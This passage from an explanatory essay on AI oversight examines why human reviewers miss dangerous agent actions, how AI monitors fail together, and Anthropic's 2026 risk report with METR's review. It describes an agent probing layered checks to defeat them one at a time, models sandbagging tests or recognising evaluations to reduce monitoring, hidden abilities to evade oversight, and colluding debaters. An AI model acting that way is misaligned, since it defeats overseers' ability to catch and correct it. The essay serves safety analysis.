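If the agent asks a technician to fit a larger reservoir to the pump, neither the sandbox nor the slow motor can prevent the change, so she is the last safeguard. She may not know why the reservoir is small, and every earlier request from the agent may have been sensible.

### Control and oversight

"Human oversight" can refer to two different jobs, which *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) calls control and oversight. Control takes place before or while a system acts, to prevent failures. Oversight mostly comes afterwards or belongs to management and policy, and includes finding failures, repairing the damage, and giving people reasons to avoid the next one. The chemist exercises control when she approves an order before it goes out, and oversight when she reads last week's pump records and finds that the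 agent kept adding reagent to a cold flask.

The line between oversight and control isn't sharp. Someone who watches the agent live and can step in is doing what Manheim and Homewood call active oversight, which prevents harm only if it triggers some form of control. For example, an operator who sees a runaway reaction on a screen needs a way to stop the pump.

Controlling a system requires either limits set in advance or a person who can judge each case as it arises. Preset limits suit systems that engineers understand well. A car's fuel injection, for example, works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers build the limits in.

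Oversight needs a person who can recognise a failure. A second reviewer may catch an error that the first missed because she was tired, but probably won't catch one that the first missed because of a gap in knowledge they share. Reviewing events afterwards works best when people can undo the harm, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment days later. It is less useful when the harm is irreversible, as with an explosion.

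### Why people are poor monitors

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate, such as watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The operator gets less practice because the machine does the routine work, but still has to step in when something unusual happens. A chemist who hasn't run a reaction by hand for a year may have to rescue one that an AI agent couldn't handle.

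Watching is also hard in itself. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, once a second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Psychologists call this decline in performance the vigilance decrement.

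*Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that a more reliable machine can make the problem worse, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. The lawyer Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. Its automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots didn't monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they couldn't recover.

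Automation bias can mislead even people who are paying attention. In a 2016 experiment that Htin discusses, a robot guided 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. Half of them saw it make obvious mistakes on the way. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving by the door they had come in through. The experiment was small, and some participants may reasonably have assumed that an emergency robot knew a better route, though this was much less reasonable for those who had just watched it get lost.

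### What people approve

In its manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%.

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them. That may be right, but the rate alone isn't enough to tell. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.99% of requests.

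A controlled experiment provides better evidence. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on programming tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about approvals. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

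Anthropic also ran an automated check on the same dangerous commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The human reviewers would have added little to it, since they caught six of the 116 commands it allowed.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The drop from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between people, since those who click quickly get through more requests. And Anthropic was justifying its plan to make the automated check the default for many customers. Still, people would have to do several times better on their own projects before anyone could rely on their approval alone.

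Evidence from real use also favors the automated check, but it is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

Many users also turn off approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. Most of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

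One remedy is to ask for permission less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use, because the agent could work freely within set boundaries and had to ask only before crossing one. A session with 100 requests would then have 16, well below the 50 after which the testers did worst. But fewer requests won't be enough, because the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on.

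People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that users read the plans. The laboratory might therefore get more from a chemist who reviews each day's experiments than from one who approves every movement of the arm.

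### One warranted stop in 560

Even a much better reviewer would face a problem of arithmetic. Suppose one of the agent's actions in 10,000 is harmful. The reviewer stops 90% of harmful actions and, by mistake, 5% of harmless ones. The chance that an action she stops is really harmful is

(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0018,

or about 1 in 560. In 10,000 actions she makes about 500 stops, and on average fewer than one of them is warranted.

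The stops may still be worth making. If each unnecessary stop spoils a €200 batch and each warranted one prevents a €2 million fire, the laboratory loses about €111,000 in batches for every fire it prevents.

The reviewer may not be able to keep this up. After hundreds of unnecessary stops, her colleagues will probably complain and she may start to doubt her own judgement. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to approve more actions, but that also lets more harmful ones through. For half of her stops to be warranted while she still caught 90% of harmful actions, her false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1 in 11,000, a level of accuracy few people could reach at any task.

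The calculation depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are. If the same reviewer checked only a preselected set of actions in which one in 100 was harmful, she would be right in about 15% of her stops.

### Too fast and too many

If the agent sends 10,000 commands a day and the chemist spends ten seconds checking each one, she needs almost 28 hours to check a day's commands. People do this job badly, and the laboratory would need at least four of them working full eight-hour shifts.

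Human overseers may also be too slow to prevent harm. Manheim and Homewood point out that active oversight works only if a person can understand a problem and respond before the harm occurs. Oversight can fail this test even when the system isn't especially fast. A language model may take a minute to change a large program, while its engineers might need days to understand the consequences.

Making the agent wait for approval solves this, but often at the cost of the reason for using it. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, argues that machine learning is attractive partly because it is faster and cheaper than people. He proposes that people set the limits of safe behaviour instead of judging each action. In the laboratory, this could work as follows:

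1. The chemist sets limits for the week's experiments, such as which reagents the agent may combine and how much of each.
2. A program enforces these limits on every command, at machine speed.
3. Another program looks for unusual changes, such as a reaction that gives off more heat than it did last week.
4. If it finds one, the agent pauses and the chemist decides whether to change the limits.

She then makes a few decisions a week, with time to think about each. The scheme depends on the third step, because she won't look at a change the program doesn't detect. Manheim described the scheme as a stopgap and knew of no existing system that worked this way.

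AI monitors now do much of the first review of what agents do, and people mainly see the cases that the monitors flag. Ordinary users may also have no specialist checking the output for them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that much of the responsibility for checking generative AI falls to its users, and that companies advise them to verify important information. One of Claude's intrusions in 2026 went unnoticed for about seven months, so having plenty of time doesn't guarantee that anyone looks.

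### Do people and AI decide better together?

Adding a person to an AI system can make its decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23).

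When people were better than the AI, combining the two worked better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people lowered its performance (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

One study in the analysis shows both effects with the same design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
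| Recognising birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |

People knew more than the AI about birds and corrected many of its mistakes. With the hotel reviews, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, human review will become less useful on each task as AI overtakes the reviewers.

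Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with generative AI in 420 newer papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

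However, average accuracy is an imperfect measure of how useful a person is as a safeguard. In most of these experiments, a person who wrongly overruled the AI gave a wrong answer. But if the chemist can only stop an experiment, and stopping it is safe, wrongly overruling the AI wastes time and materials without causing an accident. So a person with mediocre judgment can still be a useful safeguard, as long as she can veto the AI's actions but can't order something dangerous instead.

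Breast cancer screening shows that people and AI can work well together. Gommers and colleagues reported on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the comparison group, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist usually read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. In the trial's interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

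The trial didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. It also didn't measure how often they caught its mistakes. But fewer than one woman in 100 in such a programme has cancer, and the radiologists working without AI still found nearly three-quarters of the cases. People can evidently detect rare problems when they have years of training and can examine the evidence for themselves. A programmer who sees one line of code in the middle of another task is in a much worse position to spot a mistake.

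The AI also directed the radiologists' effort to the images that needed it most. This fits a finding in *AutoAnalysis* that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. That result is exploratory, and other features of those experiments might explain it.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

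- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

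Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. It also removed machinery from the second group. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The laboratory's agent might not count as high-risk, because its purpose is to run experiments, not to protect anyone.

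The article gives overseers real powers but does less to address the causes of failure. It requires suppliers to help people "remain aware" of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still fail to resist it. Regulators will also struggle to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. For example, an inspector can confirm that a stop button works but will find it much harder to tell whether anyone would press it in time.

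### Does a human overseer excuse a bad system?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human overseer instead of fixing or abandoning the system.

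The overseer may also take the blame for a system's failures. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge". In the Uber crash of 2018, the safety driver was streaming a television programme when the software failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. She had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had given her a task at which people predictably fail.

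Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency adopted the system. This supports holding oversight to a higher standard rather than removing it. Manheim and Homewood similarly want developers to argue, for each risk, why their supervision is sufficient, and they accept that no form of supervision will be sufficient for some systems.

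To test whether Green's objection applies to it, the laboratory can ask whether it would still run the agent if the chemist caught only 14% of dangerous plans. If the pump, the sandbox and the choice of reagents would keep the risk acceptable even then, her review is extra protection. Otherwise, the laboratory is relying on her to make an unsafe system acceptable, and it needs good evidence that she can.

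### When oversight works

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence and reply that it describes badly designed oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier research that lists four conditions an overseer must meet. For the chemist, they might mean the following:

- **Causal power:** she can stop the pump herself, and stopping it leaves the flask safe.
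- **Epistemic access:** she sees the stock list, the thermometer and the plan, and knows enough chemistry to recognise a dangerous one.
- **Self-control:** she is alert, and neither fatigue nor pressure makes her decisions for her.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to find problems, and her manager doesn't penalise her for delays.

Manheim and Homewood's work adds a fifth condition, time: she must be able to understand the problem and act before the harm occurs. Their paper also suggests a simple measure of supervision, which multiplies the share of cases that somebody reviews by the share of failures they detect and the share they put right. If the chemist reads half of the plans, recognises 80% of the dangerous ones and stops 90% of those in time, she prevents

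0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36%

of the accidents that would otherwise have happened. The quickest improvement would be to read the other half, provided that the extra work didn't make her less careful.

A laboratory can measure how often its human overseer catches dangerous plans by planting some among the AI system's real ones and setting the equipment to ignore them. If the overseer catches 29 planted plans in a row, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the overseer catches at least 90% of plans like those. Planting plans also makes dangerous ones more common, which may keep the overseer attentive. The test provides little evidence about whether the overseer would catch dangers that the people who wrote the planted plans didn't think of.

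Designers can make automation bias less likely by having the overseer decide first. Htin describes a sentencing system in which judges enter their own reasoning before they see the computer's risk score, and then have to reconcile any differences. The chemist could likewise write down the largest safe dose of a reagent before she opens the agent's plan. This is slow, so it suits a few important decisions a day rather than 10,000 commands.

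These measures help only while she can judge the chemistry herself. If the agent designs a reaction she can't follow, she has no dose of her own to write down, and she is in the same position as someone who builds a superintelligent AI's invention without understanding it. If the laboratory is willing to wait, she can still refuse to run the reaction until somebody else works out what it does.

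## Whether the safeguards fail together

The sandbox, the force limit and the chemist each fail sometimes, so the risk depends on how often they fail at the same time. If each lets through one dangerous action in 100 and their failures are unrelated, one in a million gets past all three. Defence in depth relies on this multiplication, yet according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers of protection for AI without saying how much protection each layer adds. That depends largely on whether the layer fails for the same reasons as the others.

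### Holes that line up

The psychologist James Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human error* (2000). Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes are active failures, such as a technician's slip. Others come from latent conditions, weaknesses that designers and managers introduce long before the accident, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts.

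Perneger (2005) points out in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that the holes in this model open and close at random rather than through deliberate action. Latent conditions already make that assumption less realistic. If the laboratory is short of staff, the chemist reads plans in a hurry and nobody has time to update the sandbox, so one hiring decision opens holes in two slices. The assumption is far less realistic for an agent that is looking for a way through, because it doesn't have to wait for the holes to line up by chance.

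### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently, so that a majority vote among them would be very reliable. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar signals and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

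Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

As far as anyone could tell, the students hadn't copied from each other, and each of the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different arrangements. People who work separately can still find the same part of a problem hard, and the students named surprisingly similar parts as hard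 in a questionnaire.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. They said that the combination may be less reliable than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities predicts, but not that extra versions are useless. Most of the programmers had little work experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer also wrote a version that shared several faults with others.

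Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program because language models have made them cheap to write. If a single model writes all the versions, they may well share more faults than the students' programs did.

### Working out the cost of a shared cause

Engineers often estimate the effect of common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. Suppose each of *n* similar safeguards fails with probability *q*, and a fraction *β* of those failures comes from a cause that defeats all of them. The chance that they all fail is then approximately

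*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)^*n*.

The first term is the shared cause. The second is the chance that every safeguard fails separately. With three safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands, and a tenth of failures sharing a cause, this gives

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ = 0.001 + 0.0000007,

or about one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, which another similar safeguard does nothing to reduce:

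| Number of similar safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The fourth safeguard lowers the risk by less than 0.1%. Cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would do far more, reducing the joint failure rate of the original three to about one in 9,900. Alternatively, a fourth safeguard of a different kind could bring the rate down to one in 10,000 if it failed for unrelated reasons, even if it missed one dangerous action in ten.

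Perneger asked 85 people who knew the Swiss cheese model well how, in terms of the metaphor, to make a health system safer. They could choose several answers, and 89% chose plugging a hole, while 32% chose adding a slice. Perneger counted both as correct, but plugging a hole is much better when the slices share it.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats every safeguard. It also needs a value for *β*, which is hard to estimate for a new kind of system.

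### What AI safeguards have in common

An agent that probes every layer can itself cause the layers to fail together. Suppose three checks each let through one attempt in 100. An agent that has to get past all three at once by luck needs a million attempts on average. But if it can tell which check stopped it and keep the part of its attempt that worked, it can get past them one after another in about 300 attempts, because the attempts needed for each check add up instead of multiplying. Vague error messages would reduce this advantage, but would also make honest mistakes harder to fix.

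Several safeguards may also depend on one supplier or one configuration. If the laboratory's sandbox, monitor and approval screen all run under the same administrator account, a stolen password defeats all three. A safeguard can itself cause a failure, as in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. Bloomfield and Rushby list that outage among failures that came largely from unexpected interactions between parts of a larger system.

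People can remove several safeguards at once, often for a test. Reason describes how the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another before the reactor exploded. In Anthropic's evaluation incidents, the filters against hacking were deliberately turned off, and the isolation was also missing because of a mistake.

Finally, a laboratory might use one AI model to watch another, and several more to watch the first. Monitors built from similar models may overlook the same things. Researchers have recently begun to measure this.

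### How much a second AI monitor adds

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that read an agent's proposed action and decide whether to allow it. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. In the beta-factor model, that is a shared fraction of about 46%, far above the 10% in the example.

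A much simpler safeguard was a better partner. It was a list of 174 text patterns, such as signs of a dangerous command, and on its own it missed 13.4% of the actions. But the list and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would perform equally well:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer).

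For the two judges, this is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3. Across all the pairs, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the patterns plus one judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1.

The result doesn't show that a list of patterns is enough. When tested on cloud-computing actions it wasn't written for, the list missed 53%. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards either, and an attacker who knows the patterns can write a command that matches none of them. Yang found no sign that the list and the judges failed together, but the data were too limited to show that they fail independently.

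A safeguard can also improve without improving the combination. When Yang added patterns for cloud computing, the list missed a fifth fewer actions overall, but it caught no more of the actions that any three judges had let through.

One judge often referred the decision to a person instead of blocking the action. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if those referrals count as catches, but 9.8% if they don't. If the reviewers were no better than the testers who rejected about 14% of dangerous commands, the judge and reviewer together would miss about 8.7%. Reviewers would probably pay more attention to an action that a monitor had flagged, but the combined miss rate would still depend heavily on how many of the referred dangerous actions they rejected.

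Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied a different task, in which AI judges choose the better of two answers. They estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The ten main judges, which used five small models with two prompt styles, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

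Buying monitors from different companies may therefore help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike in models from the same developer, and also in more accurate models. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, using different developers made almost no difference. Mixing strong and weak models worked better, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But a more varied panel isn't always more accurate. The majority verdict of the three leading models was correct 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group of eleven.

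Combining separately measured failure rates is even less reliable when attackers adapt to the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that this method underestimated the whole stack's failure rate in every comparison precise enough to tell.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Developers also rely on several alignment techniques, which are methods of building, training or adjusting a model so that it behaves well. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions.

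Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions include a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, a sudden jump in ability, and answers that are nearly as hard to judge as to produce.

The techniques that are easiest to adopt overlap the most in how they could fail. Learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all fit easily into the way companies already train models, but the same five conditions could defeat all three. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaves well in training but draws the wrong lesson from it and behaves dangerously elsewhere.

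Dung and Mai see more promise in combining techniques with different weaknesses. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but fails if they collude. Representation engineering, which changes patterns of activity inside the network, is unaffected by collusion but might be defeated by a deceptive model. By their count, the two techniques together cover nearly all of the seven conditions.

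One exception is the condition that developers may be unwilling to accept a technique's expense or its effect on performance. Adding a technique with smaller drawbacks doesn't help, because a developer who uses both has to accept the drawbacks of both. Dung and Mai are unsure how large these drawbacks would be for debate.

They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on informed judgement rather than measurement. It is also not fully consistent about one technique, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs. In their table they list it as having no weakness to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They deliberately left out monitoring and other controls outside the model, which they consider promising partly because these work so differently from the techniques they analysed. The laboratory's slow pump, for instance,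 doesn't depend on how the agent was trained.

### Designing safeguards to fail differently

Supporters of layering can reply that engineers don't have to leave diversity to chance, a point Knight and Leveson make themselves. Hardware designers search for causes that could make several parts fail at once, then change the design to remove those causes. Copying a part isn't enough. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

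Designers can also make a system default to a safe state when its components disagree. Swedish State Railways ran two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red whenever the programs gave different results. A mistake in one program then delays a train, and only the same mistake in both can cause a collision. The laboratory could similarly stop the arm unless each planned pour passes two different checks.

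Bloomfield and Rushby accept that varied systems are generally more reliable, but they see no feasible way to confirm that failures are independent. Some situations are hard for every system, and testers keep finding new ones. Engineers can at least look for signs that failures are *not* independent, as Yang did with the AI judges.

They also warn that different safeguards often rely on the same input, such as a self-driving car's picture of the road, so an error in that input can make them fail together. In the laboratory, the label on the waste bottle is a shared input of this kind.

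Their answer is to avoid relying on the multiplication. If the last layer meets the safety target by itself, as a nuclear plant's shutdown system does, a rough estimate of the other layers' independence is good enough. This works for the laboratory's flask, because a slow pump and a small reservoir can limit the heat whatever else goes wrong. It helps less with the waste bottle, because no comparably simple device keeps acid away from bleach.

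### The laboratory's three safeguards compared

The sandbox, the force limit and the chemist mostly guard against different harms, but all three can help to prevent one particular accident, in which the arm swings into a technician and injures her. The sandbox keeps the agent away from the arm's safety settings. The force limit softens any blow. The chemist rejects plans that move the arm while people are working beside it. Some causes would defeat only one of the three, and others could defeat them all:

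| Cause | Sandbox | Force limit | Chemist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaw in the sandbox software | Fails | Holds if it is built into the motor, but may fail if it is a software setting | Holds, unless the agent can change what she sees |
| Tired reviewer | Holds | Holds | May fail |
| Wrong figure for the weight the arm carries | Holds | May fail | May fail, if she relies on the same figure |
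| Convincing but false explanation from the agent | Fails if someone grants an exception | Fails if someone raises the limit | May fail |
| Staff switch safeguards off for a test | Fails | Fails if staff can switch it off | Fails if nobody reviews the test |

These safeguards have less in common than three AI monitors would, but how much less depends largely on where the force limit is implemented. If it is a setting on a computer that the agent can reach once it is outside the sandbox, a flaw that lets the agent out defeats both the sandbox and the force limit. Feng and colleagues warn that people who assess software security and physical safety separately can overlook such connections.

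The last two rows of the table involve people, who can weaken all three safeguards even if each uses different technology. Suppose staff switch everything off for one working day in 1,000, or about once every four years. If dangerous commands are as likely on that day as on any other, one in 1,000 will meet no safeguard. That is as bad as the example with the shared tenth, even if the three safeguards never fail on any other day. The true figure could easily be higher, because an agent is more likely to do something unusual during a test. A rule that staff may switch off only one safeguard at a time, and must keep people away from the arm while they do, would inconvenience the laboratory very little.

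## How much residual risk remains and who may accept it

Some risk remains however well the laboratory combines its safeguards, and somebody has to decide whether to run the agent anyway. Older industries make such decisions using numerical targets, safety cases, and a rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. They developed these methods for machines whose failures engineers could count or calculate, so not all of these methods apply to AI.

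### How other industries decide

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures applies to a machine, while Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets limits on the risk to each person. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggested that work should not expose an employee to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000, or a member of the public to one above 1 in 10,000. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

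In an earlier example, the laboratory could expect an accident about once every ten years, based on an invented figure of one dangerous plan in 1,000 experiments. If one such accident in 50 killed the technician, her yearly risk of death would be 1 in 500, twice the limit. Without a measured rate of dangerous plans, the laboratory can't tell whether the technician's risk exceeds the limit.

British law also requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. A 1949 court case about a miner's death established that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a screen with an interlock costs €5,000, lasts ten years, and cuts the technician's yearly risk of death from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000. Over ten years it prevents 0.0018 deaths on average, which is worth €3,600 if society values preventing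 a death at €2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject the screen, but under ALARP the laboratory has to install it because €5,000 is not grossly more than €3,600.

This calculation also needs the failure rates with and without the screen. Regulators can often avoid the calculation by asking whether a company follows recognised good practice, but Carlucci and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI has no established risk-management standard to compare with. ALARP still settles the easy cases. Checking whether a test environment can reach the internet takes almost no effort, so a developer could hardly justify leaving it out, whatever the failure rate.

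A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The operator writes the case, and the regulator has to accept it before the platform can operate.

For the laboratory's flask, the main claim might be that no command from the agent can overheat the mixture. It would rest on three smaller claims: the pump can't exceed half a millilitre a second, the reservoir holds only 50 millilitres, and the arm can't refill it. Each needs its own evidence, such as a test of the pump. A critic can then look for the claim with the least support, much as someone applying the weakest-link rule would do for a test sandbox.

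A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod, which had flown for more than 30 years, was safe anyway.

A safety case is the only one of these methods that can do without a failure rate, provided none of its claims contains one. That is probably one reason AI developers have turned to it. Carlucci and colleagues found no usable rate for loss of control over an AI system because nobody has an established way to break the route to a catastrophe into steps with measurable probabilities, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still too immature to provide reliable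 numbers.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, works much like a safety case. One part concerns the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation would misuse that access because of a fault in its aims, for example by sabotaging safety research. This part covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased system called Model 2. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, Anthropic now rates this risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

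The argument has eight main claims, and Anthropic is much more confident of some than of others:

| Claim | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| The models have strong abilities to evade oversight in secret | "unlikely" |
| They have severe faults in their aims that show up widely but that nobody has noticed | "very unlikely" |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe caused by known faults, or by unknown ones that appear only in some situations | "likely" |
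| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe caused by unknown faults that show up widely | "somewhat likely" |

In the worst case, Anthropic relies more on the fault being absent than on its safeguards catching it. The evidence for absence is largely that nobody has seen such a fault, which is informative only if the models can't hide one. Much of the rest of the argument therefore depends on the claim about secret abilities.

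Anthropic says its models' secret abilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly as models grow. It also says models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that a model might deliberately do badly on a test to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. If an agent recognises a test, the laboratory learns how it behaves when it knows it is being watched.

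### An outside review

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their findings in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or on training the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

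The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during that process.

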